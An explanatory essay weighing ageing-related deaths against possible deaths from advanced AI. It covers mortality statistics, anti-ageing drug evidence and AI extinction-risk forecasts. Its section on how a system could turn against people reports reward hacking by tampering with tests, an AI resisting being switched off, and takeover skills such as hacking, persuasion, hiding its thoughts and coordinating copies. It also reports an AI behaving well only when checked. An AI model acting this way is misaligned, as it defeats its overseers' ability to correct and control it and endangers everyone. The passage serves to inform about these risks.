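# Deaths from ageing now and possible deaths from advanced AI: how to set priorities between them

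## What is being compared, and how many deaths are at stake?

Most deaths today are ageing-related, meaning they are caused by diseases whose risk rises steeply with age, such as heart disease, most cancers, stroke or dementia. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly all intellectual work, might speed up medicine enough to end most of these deaths, but it might also kill everyone. Setting priorities between the two problems means weighing deaths that happen every day at a known rate against the possibility that everyone dies at once.

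### From a campaign against ageing to a dispute over AI

The comparison began with a campaign that had little to do with AI. From the early 2000s, the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey argued that medicine should treat ageing itself instead of its diseases one by one. In an interview reported in Big Think's *The Future of Immortality*, he said that bringing the defeat of ageing forward by a day would save 100,000 lives. Others adopted the figure, including the philosopher Julian Savulescu, who said at the World Economic Forum that 100,000 of the 150,000 deaths each day are age-related (Savulescu 2009).

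In 2005 another philosopher, Nick Bostrom, turned the argument into a story, "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant", in which a dragon stands for ageing. The dragon, which no weapon can hurt, demands thousands of people every day. The kingdom gets used to it. Officials learn to deliver the victims efficiently, and moralists teach that the dragon belongs to the natural order. When experts see how to build a missile that could pierce its scales, the king takes years to back them. The missile works, and the king realises that an earlier start would have saved everyone the dragon ate in the meantime. Bostrom's point is that delaying research leads to deaths even when nobody counts them. Kuruc and Manley make the same point in *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging*, where they write that some people will die just before effective treatments arrive, and would have had more healthy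 years if others had tried harder, earlier.

The weapon in the fable threatens only the dragon, but advanced AI could threaten people too. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI because they think it would almost certainly kill everyone. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, since everyone now alive is on course to die within decades. He rejects the common comparison of AI development to Russian roulette and compares it instead to surgery for severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient, but the untreated disease will too, and is a little more likely to do so each day. If the patient waits, a more skilful surgeon may or may not become available.

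### Two decisions

The dragon and the heart patient belong to different decisions, which are easy to run together.

One is the funding decision of how to divide money and talent between research on ageing and AI safety, the work of keeping advanced AI from causing catastrophe. Donors, governments and people choosing a career face it. Kuruc and Manley argue one side, noting that the basic biology of ageing received about $390 million of the US National Institutes of Health's $45 billion budget in 2022, less than 1%. *Fighting Aging as an Effective Altruism Cause* addresses donors who want to do the most good per dollar, and argues in terms of the cost of a year of healthy life.

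The other, the pace decision, is how fast to develop AI that might both end ageing and kill people. It is mainly up to governments and AI companies, and it is the subject of Bostrom's paper.

In the funding decision, ageing research and AI safety compete only for resources. A dollar spent on one takes at most a dollar from the other, and a society could fund more of both by spending less on something else. In the pace decision, a single choice affects both death tolls. Delaying AI by a year gives safety researchers another year to work, but if it would have ended ageing, the delay also means another year of deaths that superintelligence would have prevented. Answering one question therefore does not answer the other. Someone may believe that the next million dollars would do most good in AI safety and still think that a long moratorium would cause more deaths than it prevented. It is also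 consistent to want both a halt to AI and far more money for ordinary ageing research.

### How many people die, and how many of them from ageing

About 63 million people died in 2025, out of a world population of around 8.2 billion, according to *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023), which is kept up to date with United Nations figures. UN projections imply 63.63 million deaths in 2026, or 174,349 a day (Statistics Times, *World death and birth rate*, 2026). The familiar figures of "170,000 a day" and "62 million a year" fit 2024, for which the 2025 edition of *World death and birth rate* gives 62.39 million deaths. They are now slightly low but still good enough as round numbers.

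The Global Burden of Disease study, which uses its own statistical model, estimates fewer deaths. *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries* (GBD 2023 Demographics Collaborators, 2025) estimates that 60.1 million people died in 2023 (range 59.0 to 61.1 million), or about 165,000 a day.

All of these totals cover every cause of death, so they include 4.67 million children under five and people who die in wars and road crashes. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day also covers all causes, and using it as a count of deaths from ageing alone overstates those deaths by roughly a third to a half.

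Ageing's share of deaths depends on how it is defined, and there is no standard definition. The simplest method goes by age at death. In *Why it is a sin NOT to strive to develop medicine*, De Grey reasons that any disease of old age is a late stage of something that goes on throughout life, so whatever kills older people counts as death from ageing. This gives him a figure of two thirds of all deaths. The method counts an 85-year-old who dies of pneumonia or after a fall, which is an advantage because, as Kuruc and Manley point out, old age is also a major risk factor for fatal infections and accidents. But the result depends on the age chosen as the cutoff, and the method can exclude a fatal heart attack at 55 while including a pensioner's death in a plane crash.

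People are also dying at older ages. The GBD 2023 Demographics Collaborators estimate that the age group with the most deaths was babies in their first year in 1990 and people aged 80 to 84 in 2023. The United Nations expects more than half of all deaths to occur at 80 or over by the late 2050s, up from 17% in 1995. Any estimate of the share of deaths due to ageing that is based on age at death therefore goes out of date, and de Grey's two thirds is, if anything, low for today.

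A different method sorts deaths by cause. Our World in Data's *Causes of Death* attributes about 75% of the 60.0 million deaths in 2023 to non-communicable diseases, the group that contains heart disease and cancer, and about 14% to infections. *How Am I Going To Die?* (Chamie, 2026) gives the same proportions. These figures are easy to look up, but non-communicable disease is only a rough proxy for ageing. The category includes asthma and type 1 diabetes, which mostly begin early in life, and excludes pneumonia in the very old. The statistics also assign one underlying cause to each death, although many old people die with several diseases.

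Researchers can instead test each disease for its link with age. In *Measuring population ageing*, Chang, Skirbekk and colleagues (2019) examined 293 diseases and injuries in the Global Burden of Disease data. They identified 92 whose rate of new cases among adults rises quadratically with age, meaning that it climbs faster as people get older. These 92 include five infectious diseases and six kinds of injury, such as falls, and together made up 51.3% of the disease burden among adults in 2017.

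That 51.3% is a share of the burden, not of deaths. Chang and colleagues measured burden in disability-adjusted life-years, which add the years people lose by dying early to the years they live in poor health. Mental and musculoskeletal disorders, none of which passed the test, cause many years of poor health but comparatively few deaths, so ageing's share of the burden is well below its share of deaths.

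*What Is an Aging-Related Disease?* (Le Couteur and Thillainadesan, 2022) sets a stricter test, under which new cases must keep becoming more frequent into the oldest ages. Of the 92 non-communicable diseases examined, 22 qualified, including ischaemic heart disease, stroke and dementia. Lung cancer, prostate cancer and Parkinson's disease did not, because they belong to a group in which new cases mostly level off or decline late in life. Le Couteur and Thillainadesan stress that only biological research can show what ageing causes.

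The looser definition seems better for counting deaths that a treatment for ageing might prevent. Lung cancer is rare at 25 and common at 70, and a therapy that kept people in the physical condition of a 25-year-old would presumably prevent much of it, whether or not the disease becomes rarer again at 90. A reasonable range is then two thirds to three quarters of all deaths, which at the 2026 rate means 42 to 48 million ageing-related deaths a year, or roughly 116,000 to 131,000 a day.

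It makes sense to count these diseases together rather than treat each as its own problem, because a person cured of cancer at 80 still has an 80-year-old's heart and brain. Abolishing any one disease would therefore add less life than its death count suggests. *Recent Developments in the Ethics, Science, and Politics of Life-Extension*, a review by Bostrom, quotes three researchers who were critics of the anti-ageing trade. They thought slowing ageing would do far more for health and length of life than eliminating heart disease, cancer and stroke.

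### What a 1% risk amounts to

To put a daily toll and a possible catastrophe on one scale, most writers use expected value: the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that the extinction risk from AI, the probability that it kills every human being, is 1%. The figure is only an illustration, and serious estimates lie on both sides of it. With 8.2 billion people alive,

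0.01 × 8.2 billion = 82 million expected deaths.

A 1% risk comes to 82 million expected deaths. At the current 63 million deaths a year, that equals about 16 months of deaths from all causes, or 21 to 23 months of ageing-related deaths. Expected deaths are proportional to the risk, so a 10% risk comes to 820 million, or 13 years of deaths from all causes, and a 0.1% risk to less than seven weeks.

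The 16-month figure is correct, but it doesn't show which problem is larger in a given year, because ordinary deaths are a yearly count and the 1% risk has no stated period. If the risk builds up evenly over ten years, it adds 8.2 million expected deaths a year, about 13% of the present toll. If it is spread over a century, it adds 0.8 million a year, a little over 1%.

It also treats all deaths alike, although some people lose far more years of life than others. Extinction would kill people of every age, who have on average about 40 years left by Bostrom's rounding. A 65-year-old has about 18 years left, according to the world average in Chamie, and many ageing-related deaths happen later than that. On these figures, the 82 million expected deaths represent some 3.3 billion years of life, more than twice what would be lost if the same number of people died at 65. The average loss over all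 actual deaths is higher than 18 years because children lose so many. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (GBD 2023 Causes of Death Collaborators, 2025) reports about 1.8 billion years lost in 2023, around 30 per death. Its method produces a high figure, however, because it assumes that everyone could have had the lowest death rates found in any country.

These figures are based on the assumption that people will go on ageing as they do now. If a treatment ended ageing, someone who died the week before it arrived would have lost perhaps centuries of life, as would everyone who died in an extinction that same week. The number of years lost in a death depends on how long the person would otherwise have lived, and much of the argument about AI is about how long that would be.

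Extinction would also end all births, whereas humanity continues despite deaths from ageing. In 2025 there were 132 million births and 63 million deaths, by Ritchie and Mathieu's count. Philosophers disagree about whether the loss of future people makes extinction morally worse than 8.2 billion separate deaths. On the person-affecting view, as the term is used here, only the interests of people who already exist count, so the example does not need to be adjusted for future people. On the impersonal view, the good lives of people who may come to exist also count, so the example's figure of 82 million leaves out most of what is at stake. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view in his 2026 paper and leaves the impersonal view for later work. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003) he took the impersonal view, on which even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

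The last omission is whether anyone can prevent either loss. Tens of millions of people will die of ageing-related diseases next year, so in one sense it is fair to call these deaths certain and deaths from AI speculative, as people often do. But nobody has yet shown that a treatment can halt human ageing, so donating to ageing research is also a gamble. Kuruc and Manley, who want far more money for the research, concede that it is too young for anyone to judge how hard the problem will be.

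Priorities should depend on the marginal effect, which is the difference made by the next unit of money, effort or delay, more than on the size of each problem. For example, on de Grey's figure of 100,000 deaths a day, a grant with a 1% chance of bringing a complete cure for ageing forward by one day would postpone 1,000 deaths in expectation. An AI safety project of the same cost that lowered extinction risk by one in ten million would prevent 820 in expectation. Both probabilities are invented, and a modest change in either could reverse the ranking, while the totals of 63 million and 8.2 billion would not change. For decisions about how fast to develop AI, the unit is a month of delay, and we need to estimate how much safer AI would become in that month and how many of the people who die during it an earlier AI would have saved.

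## Can ageing be treated, and would advanced AI bring treatment sooner?

The hope that building superintelligence sooner would save people from dying of ageing depends on three claims: that ageing can be treated, that AI would speed up the development of treatments, and that only superintelligence could deliver them. The evidence is fairly good for a modest version of the first claim, mixed for the second and thin for the third.

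### Why curing one disease adds little life

From early adulthood, a person's risk of dying in the next year rises exponentially. In rich countries it doubles about every eight years, so a 70-year-old is roughly twice as likely to die this year as a 62-year-old. Suppose a cure abolishes a disease that causes half of all deaths at every age. Everyone's risk halves, which gives each person the risk that someone eight years younger used to have, and life expectancy rises by about eight years. For a disease that causes a fraction f of deaths, the gain in years is roughly

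8 × log₂(1 / (1 − f)).

Around the year 2000, heart disease caused about 30% of US deaths and cancer about 23%. The formula gives 4.1 years for eliminating heart disease and 3.0 for eliminating cancer.

Life tables, which follow an imaginary population through the death rates at each age, give much the same answer. In *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001*, the National Center for Health Statistics (2013) recalculated the US tables with each of 33 causes of death removed in turn. Eliminating heart disease would add almost 4 years to life expectancy at birth, and eliminating cancer would add more than 3. *The Rationale for Delaying Aging and the Prevention of Age-Related Diseases* gives an even lower figure, 2.87 years, for eliminating all cardiovascular disease, because patients saved from it are likely to die of something else within a couple of years.

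Recent history fits this pattern. Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller (2026), in *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*, point out that age-adjusted US death rates fell by 37.4% for heart disease and 27.3% for cancer in the first 19 years of this century. Life expectancy rose by only 1.9 years, although drug deaths among younger people also held it down.

Slowing ageing, by contrast, lowers the risk of every ageing-related disease at once. *The economic value of targeting aging* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021) models it by multiplying a person's age by a number below 1. At 0.9, an 80-year-old has the body of a 72-year-old and, on the eight-year rule, half the usual risk of dying. Someone who aged at that rate throughout life would gain seven or eight years, so slowing ageing by a tenth does about as much as curing half of everything that kills people. UIC Today's *Research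 to delay aging better investment than cancer, heart disease* describes a more cautious study, in which major advances against cancer or heart disease gave the average 51-year-old one more year and a modest delay in ageing gave two.

Ashwin, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases*, used an algorithm to group 304 diseases and injuries by the ages at which they do the most harm. Eliminating the ageing-related group would add 17.4 years to global life expectancy, compared with 3.3 years for the diseases of infancy. The gain is far larger than from eliminating heart disease and cancer separately, because a person who no longer risks a heart attack benefits more from a cure for dementia.

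Even so, removing the diseases of ageing would only bring global life expectancy to just over 90. Ashwin and colleagues explain that old people would still die of intestinal and respiratory infections, which the algorithm classes as diseases of infancy. Under their calculation, people would still have aged bodies with weak immune systems. A treatment would have to change the aged body to extend life from 90 years to centuries.

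### Where the figure of 1,400 years comes from

If people stopped ageing altogether, their yearly risk of dying, or mortality hazard, would no longer rise. With a constant hazard m, the share of people still alive after t years is e^(−mt). The average remaining life is the area under that curve:

∫₀^∞ e^(−mt) dt = 1/m.

Bostrom puts the death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries at 0.05% to 0.08% a year. Using 0.07%, he gets

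1 / 0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years.

The ends of his range give 2,000 and 1,250 years. A few very long lives pull the average up, and half the population would die within about 990 years, including about 7% in the first century.

Bostrom calls the figure conservative, because most deaths at that age have external causes such as accidents, and superintelligence could prevent many of those too. But over lifespans this long, the average also depends heavily on dangers that hardly affect life expectancy today. If wars, pandemics and other disasters added a steady 0.1% a year to the risk of death, the average would fall from 1,400 years to about 590.

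The 1,400-year figure also assumes rejuvenation. A treatment that only stopped further ageing would keep an 80-year-old's risk of dying at its current level, around 5% a year in rich countries. The same formula then gives a remaining life expectancy of 1/0.05, or 20 years. That is much more than the 8.4 years that Scott and colleagues give for an American of 80, but far less than 1,400. For people already old, almost all of the promised benefit depends on reversing ageing.

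### What treatments have achieved so far

Mammals can evidently evolve to age slowly. Kuruc and Manley note that the length of healthy life varies more than a hundredfold between mammal species, and that naked mole-rats stay healthy ten times as long as most other rodents. An isolated population of opossums with fewer predators evolved slower ageing within a few thousand years. These evolved changes act from the embryo onwards, though, while a treatment has to work on adults.

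The most reliable evidence that drugs can do this comes from the Interventions Testing Program, which the US National Institute on Aging supports. Its researchers test each drug at three sites on genetically varied mice of both sexes. They use enough mice to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in lifespan, and they publish every result. Austad and colleagues count 14 drugs or combinations that significantly lengthened life in at least one sex. Rapamycin, a drug that suppresses the immune system, did best of the single drugs, raising median lifespan by 23% in males and 26% in females. Combining it with acarbose, a diabetes drug, raised median lifespan by 29% in males. Rapamycin works about as well when mice first receive it in middle age, which is encouraging for middle-aged people.

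However, only about 15% of the agents the programme accepts lengthen life at the first dose tried, and nine of the 14 successes worked only in males. Canagliflozin, another diabetes drug, lengthened males' lives but shortened females' when treatment began at 16 months. Nothing has come close to stopping ageing, either. According to *Targeting multiple hallmarks of mammalian aging with combinations of interventions*, no single intervention has extended a mouse's life by more than 50%, and the mice that hold the record are mutants, which still die much younger than naked mole-rats.

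Some researchers doubt that these drugs slow ageing. Cancer causes 70 to 90% of natural deaths in mice, and *Targeting the “hallmarks of aging” to slow aging and treat age-related disease* reports that more than 80% of the life-extending interventions it covers also inhibit cancer. The drugs might therefore extend life only by inhibiting cancer. If so, a drug that makes mice live 25% longer would give people something closer to the three years they would gain if cancer were eliminated. Austad and colleagues reply with dissections of mice at 22 months, an age at which most are still alive. Rapamycin had reduced nine of ten kinds of age-related damage, five of them significantly, in organs as different as the heart, liver and tendons. These effects are hard to explain as cancer prevention, but they support the case for rapamycin much more than the case for drugs that nobody has examined so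 closely.

Austad and colleagues state that no drug is known to slow human ageing, and that almost all trials so far have been small studies of safety or exploratory measures. The best-known proposal, Targeting Aging with Metformin (TAME), would test whether metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, delays several late-life diseases at once. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted that outcome as a valid goal, but after nearly a decade of appeals for funding, nobody has provided the roughly $50 million the trial would cost. Metformin is off patent, so no company stands to profit from a good result.

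Metformin may also be the wrong drug. Scott and colleagues calculated that taking metformin from age 75 would add 2.9 years to life expectancy at birth, but they estimated its effects from an observational study of 41,204 men with diabetes and warned that other people might benefit less. The Interventions Testing Program could not reproduce earlier reports that metformin lengthens the lives of mice.

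Pet dogs may provide an answer sooner, since they age much faster than people but share their homes and get similar medical care. The Test of Rapamycin in Aging Dogs, which is under way, should have an 80% chance of detecting a 9% change in lifespan. A company called Loyal is running a larger trial of its own pill, LOY-002, which its brief for vets describes as a four-year, double-blind comparison with placebo in 1,300 dogs aged 10 or over. Loyal announced in January 2026 that the FDA had accepted its safety data, having earlier agreed that the drug could reasonably be expected to work (Loyal 2026). One major requirement for conditional approval was still outstanding when Veterinary Practice News published *$100M raised to advance canine longevity drug toward FDA review*. Conditional approval would let Loyal sell the pill before the trial has shown whether dogs live longer, so it should not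 count as proof that they do.

All of these drugs aim to slow ageing. The leading proposal for reversing it is partial cellular reprogramming, which sets adult cells part of the way back towards their embryonic state. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* reports that the technique has extended the remaining lives of aged animals. Too much reprogramming can make cells lose their identity or form tumours. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, co-written by a cancer-cell biologist, expresses doubt that anyone could get the amount right throughout an adult body. Reprogramming is the work described here that comes closest to what the 1,400-year figure requires, but it is also among the least tested.

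### The case for decades of progress in a few years

Bostrom expects superintelligence to speed up medicine enough to cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. He cites the 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei predicts that powerful AI could achieve in five to ten years what human biologists would have achieved in 50 to 100, and that human lifespans might double to about 150 years. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, said in a 2025 television interview that the end of disease might be within reach in about a decade. Amodei and Hassabis have both led companies that build AI, so they have a stake in these forecasts, but Amodei gives reasons for his.

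He imagines AI doing a biologist's whole job, including choosing the questions and directing the experiments. He argues that much of the progress in biology comes from a few discoveries, such as CRISPR gene editing. The same scientists often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that talent is scarcer than opportunity, and AI could supply much more talent. He accepts that experiments and trials take time, but thinks that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and that a drug with a dramatic effect needs far less testing.

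A clinical trial provides some evidence that AI can help find drugs. Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that mostly affects older people. AI helped to identify both the drug and the protein it blocks. In a randomised trial of 71 patients published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks in those on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 in those on placebo. This was a small, short trial in a single disease, so it is weak evidence of how fast AI could find a treatment for ageing.

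### What more intelligence cannot hurry

Making one stage of research faster helps only until another stage becomes the bottleneck. A treatment might need ten years of laboratory work and ten years of human trials. If AI makes the laboratory work ten times faster, the total falls from 20 years to 11, so the whole process becomes less than twice as fast.

Trials of treatments for ageing could be very long. Austad and colleagues think that proving a longevity drug works in people would take decades and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Amodei's point about dramatic effects is a good reply, but it applies much more to rejuvenation than to slower ageing. For example, about 5% of 80-year-olds die each year, and a therapy that gave them the bodies of 72-year-olds would roughly halve that rate. In a trial with 2,000 people in each group, about 100 untreated people and 50 treated people would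 die within a year, a difference too large to put down to chance.

Suppose a drug slows ageing by 10% from the day treatment starts. After a year, the patients would be biologically about five weeks younger than an untreated group, and their risk of dying would be less than 1% lower. After ten years, they would be one year younger and their risk would be about 8% lower. That difference would take just as long to appear however intelligently the drug was designed. Whether AI could deliver proven treatments within a few years therefore depends greatly on which kind of treatment it finds.

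Researchers could avoid the wait by measuring the speed of ageing directly. Austad and colleagues compare existing tests of "biological age" to a car's odometer, because researchers have to take two readings years apart to work out the speed. Austad's team hopes to find a speedometer, a set of measurements that change soon after ageing slows down, and has 12 candidates in mice. Amodei guesses that reliable biomarkers of human ageing may be the most important thing the field lacks. But researchers still have to check that the measurements predict what later happens to people. Austad and colleagues suggest taking blood from several hundred healthy adults aged 55 or 60 and testing them again ten years later. Using stored blood from older studies might shorten the delay.

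Data are scarce as well. Very few drugs have lengthened the lives of mice and none is known to slow ageing in people, so AI systems have to learn from weaker substitutes, such as results in worms. Austad and colleagues also see no evidence that language models choose drugs for the mouse programme better than human experts, whose suggestions succeed less than 20% of the time. More capable models may well do better, but checking a prediction about lifespan would still take three or four years in mice.

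Finally, a treatment saves only the people who receive it. Austad and colleagues are fairly optimistic about access, because most of the leading treatment candidates in rodents are not prohibitively expensive. The history of the measles vaccine is less encouraging. It has existed since 1963, yet measles still made up 3.5% of the global disease burden in 1990 and 0.45% in 2023, by Ashwin and colleagues' figures. Gene or cell therapies would probably spread more slowly than a vaccine. If a cure took 20 years to reach most of the world, a large share of deaths from ageing would continue during that time, however quickly AI had found it.

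### Demographers' doubts

Population statistics show little sign that people will live far longer than they do now. Jay Olshansky and colleagues studied the countries where people live longest and concluded in 2024 that radical life extension is implausible this century. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) also forecasts slower gains in life expectancy for people born between 1939 and 2000.

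The trend is less uniform than that suggests. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) examined 450 regions of Western Europe. The average yearly gain in life expectancy fell from about 100 days in the 1990s to 55 in 2018–2019 for men, and from 72 days to 35 for women. But in the regions with the highest life expectancy, the gain held steady at about two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women. Europeans have not obviously reached a ceiling, but even at the rates in these leading regions, gaining ten years of life expectancy would take 48 years for men and 80 for women.

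Cutting death rates without slowing ageing cannot do much better. Under the eight-year rule, raising life expectancy from 80 to 110 this way would require cutting the risk of death at every age by more than 90%.

Supporters of life extension can accept all of this, because past trends come from a time when nobody treated ageing. More than half of the slowdown that Andrade and colleagues forecast comes from children under five, whose death rates are already so low that they can hardly fall much further. Olshansky, quoted in Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, concludes that radical extension remains implausible unless new technologies address ageing itself. A researcher interviewed in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits for now* compares the present limit to a glass floor under death rates, and says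 that historical data cannot show whether it will break. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* makes a similar case from the advocates' side, but admits that no treatment aimed at ageing is yet in wide clinical use.

A bolder reply is that the first treatments need not be very good. De Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, argues that modest success often leads to advances far beyond what people expected. If a first treatment gave a 60-year-old 20 more years, researchers would have 20 years to produce a better one. Once each year of research adds more than a year to people's remaining lives, death from ageing keeps being postponed. Men's life expectancy in Europe's leading regions now rises by about a fifth of a year per year, so progress would have to become roughly five times faster and stay that fast. The argument shows how the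 first beneficiaries could live to see later treatments, but it gives no reason to think that those treatments will arrive on time.

### Is superintelligence needed?

Specialised AI could do much of what would speed up ageing research. Austad and colleagues describe a model that used 1,051 chemical measurements from the blood of 12-month-old mice to predict whether a treatment would lengthen life. The researchers trained it on untreated mice and on mice given four treatments known to lengthen life, then tested it on a fifth. They repeated this with each of the five treatments held out in turn, and in males the model correctly predicted longer life every time. It was an ordinary statistical model, nowhere near superintelligence. The study had only 10 to 15 mice of each sex per treatment, and nobody yet knows how well the model would identify drugs that don't work.

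A test of this kind could make screening about four times faster than a lifespan study, at about a twentieth of the cost, based on Austad and colleagues' estimate for similar measurements. Another project aims to use robots and AI to test a million interventions in worms for less than $5 million. Other researchers report that AI agents have found candidate treatments by analysing millions of molecular profiles, though it is unclear whether any will make mice live longer.

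These tools would help find and rank drugs that slow ageing. If one of these drugs extended human life by the same proportion as rapamycin extends the lives of mice, it would add around 20 years to an 80-year life. No one has shown that a gain of this size requires superintelligence. A lack of funding, rather than the need for a better design, has held up the TAME trial.

The case for superintelligence is stronger for full rejuvenation. Returning a whole body to the condition of a 20-year-old would mean repairing every organ without causing cancer, and no one has done it in any mammal. Human researchers with specialised tools might need a century or more, but this is a guess about a problem nobody yet understands well, and it could be too high or too low. Bostrom allows that effective anti-ageing therapies might come from less capable AI, or from medicine without AI, and considers how that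 would affect the best time to launch superintelligence. He varies the assumed fall in death rates without estimating how likely it is.

That likelihood affects how many deaths an earlier superintelligence would prevent. Suppose superintelligence would end ageing in 2045. If specialised AI would otherwise do so in 2075, superintelligence would prevent 30 years of ageing-related deaths. If specialised AI would do so in 2050, superintelligence would prevent only five years of deaths. If nothing else would ever end ageing, superintelligence would prevent every ageing-related death from 2045 onwards.

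## How likely is advanced AI to kill people on a vast scale?

Developing superintelligence sooner could save people from ageing only if they survived its arrival. Researchers who doubt that they would survive usually worry about one of two dangers. A misaligned AI system, one with aims its developers did not intend, might take control and kill people in the process. Or people might use an obedient system to make weapons they could not have made without it.

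### How a system could turn against people

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers score well, rather than writing its goals into code. A system can score well for reasons that nobody intended. If it earns points whenever its software passes a set of tests, it may learn to write good software or to tamper with the tests.

This is a nuisance in a weak system but could be disastrous in a superintelligence. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, explains why, drawing on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Intelligence and good intentions are independent, so a cleverer system is not automatically kinder. Resources also help with almost any goal. A system that aimed only to calculate digits of pi would do better with more computers and electricity, and worse if someone switched it off. It might kill people without hating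 them, by building so many mines and power plants that Earth became uninhabitable.

A common first objection is that a machine has no wants. The usual answer is that a chess program has no desires in the human sense but still defends its king, because its designers built it to pick moves that win. The mathematician Timothy Gowers made this objection in a conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers 2026), he says that people who have studied the subject answered his old arguments long ago, though he remains undecided about the risk.

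A hostile system would also need the means to win. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, thinks four kinds of skill would be enough. *Media Monitor* (2026) lists them as hacking, to take over computers and move between them; persuasion, to get people to act for the system; hiding its thoughts; and coordinating many copies of itself. Irving adds that AI companies deliberately train for similar abilities. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, expects such a system to recruit human allies and play its opponents off against each other. In a lecture reported by Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he said the public might not be able to tell whether AI, a government or a company was to blame for a crisis, which would make it harder for a government to intervene.

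These arguments show that a misaligned superintelligence would be dangerous, but they provide much less evidence about how often training would produce one. McAleese points out that a goal picked at random would almost certainly be bad for people, but developers do not pick goals at random. They train systems on human writing and correct bad behaviour when they see it. Much of the dispute is about whether this training gives a system the intended goals or only teaches it to behave well when someone is checking.

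### How people could use AI to kill

Few people who want to kill at random have the skill to do it on a large scale. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people. An AI system that could explain why each step had gone wrong might have removed much of the difficulty of making the weapons.

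Researchers study this danger in uplift trials, which compare what people can do with and without AI. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei says Anthropic has seen concerning results in biological uplift trials and has blocked potential attempts to use its models for bioweapons. The company filters dangerous requests, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's safety disclosures, notes that one filter had a gap for eleven months before anyone at Anthropic noticed.

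The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, nearly 3% of everyone alive. The same share today would be about 230 million, and an engineered virus could kill more. Killing everyone would be much harder, because some people live in isolation and others would quarantine themselves or develop vaccines. Misuse of AI therefore adds more to the risk of mass death than to the risk of extinction.

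### Surveys and forecasting panels

McAleese reports two early surveys of experts. In a 2014 survey, respondents on average gave human-level AI an 18% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. In a 2016 survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a much larger survey, conducted in late 2023 and answered by 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those invited. Some respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the chance that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The second median is higher even though losing control is only one way for AI to cause that outcome and so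 should be less likely. Both questions also cover futures in which people survive without power, so neither figure is an estimate of deaths.

Publishing AI research does not make someone an expert on AI's dangers. Field (2025), in *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the standard name for the argument that resources help with almost any goal. But many people who have studied the arguments closely did so because they were already worried.

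Forecasting tournaments try to get round this problem by bringing in people who have proved good at prediction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute invited 89 superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records on questions about world events, and 80 specialists in various risks. They spent months forecasting and trying to persuade each other. Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, report the medians for AI by 2100:

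| Event | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |

The specialists' estimate of extinction risk was about eight times as high as the superforecasters'. Both groups thought mass death several times more likely than extinction.

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within about a year, and nobody has a track record on questions about 2100. Superforecasters' record on AI is poor. When the institute checked the tournament's early questions in 2025, it found that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Forecasters who underestimate the speed of AI progress may also underestimate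 its dangers, but the institute found no relationship between accuracy on the early questions and concern about extinction. The tournament's risk estimates are also old, because it ended shortly before ChatGPT was released.

A newer panel from the same institute has focused on how fast AI will advance. In 2025 its experts gave, on average, a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI would outperform any human software engineer and do years of research in days or weeks.

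### What individual researchers think

Some recent estimates are far higher. Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in 2026, gave his in November as a private citizen. He told Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano* that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three unless development slowed. In a lecture quoted by Wells (2026) in *Driverless*, he said the chance of a takeover in the next three years was "something like a coin flip" if development went ahead at full speed.

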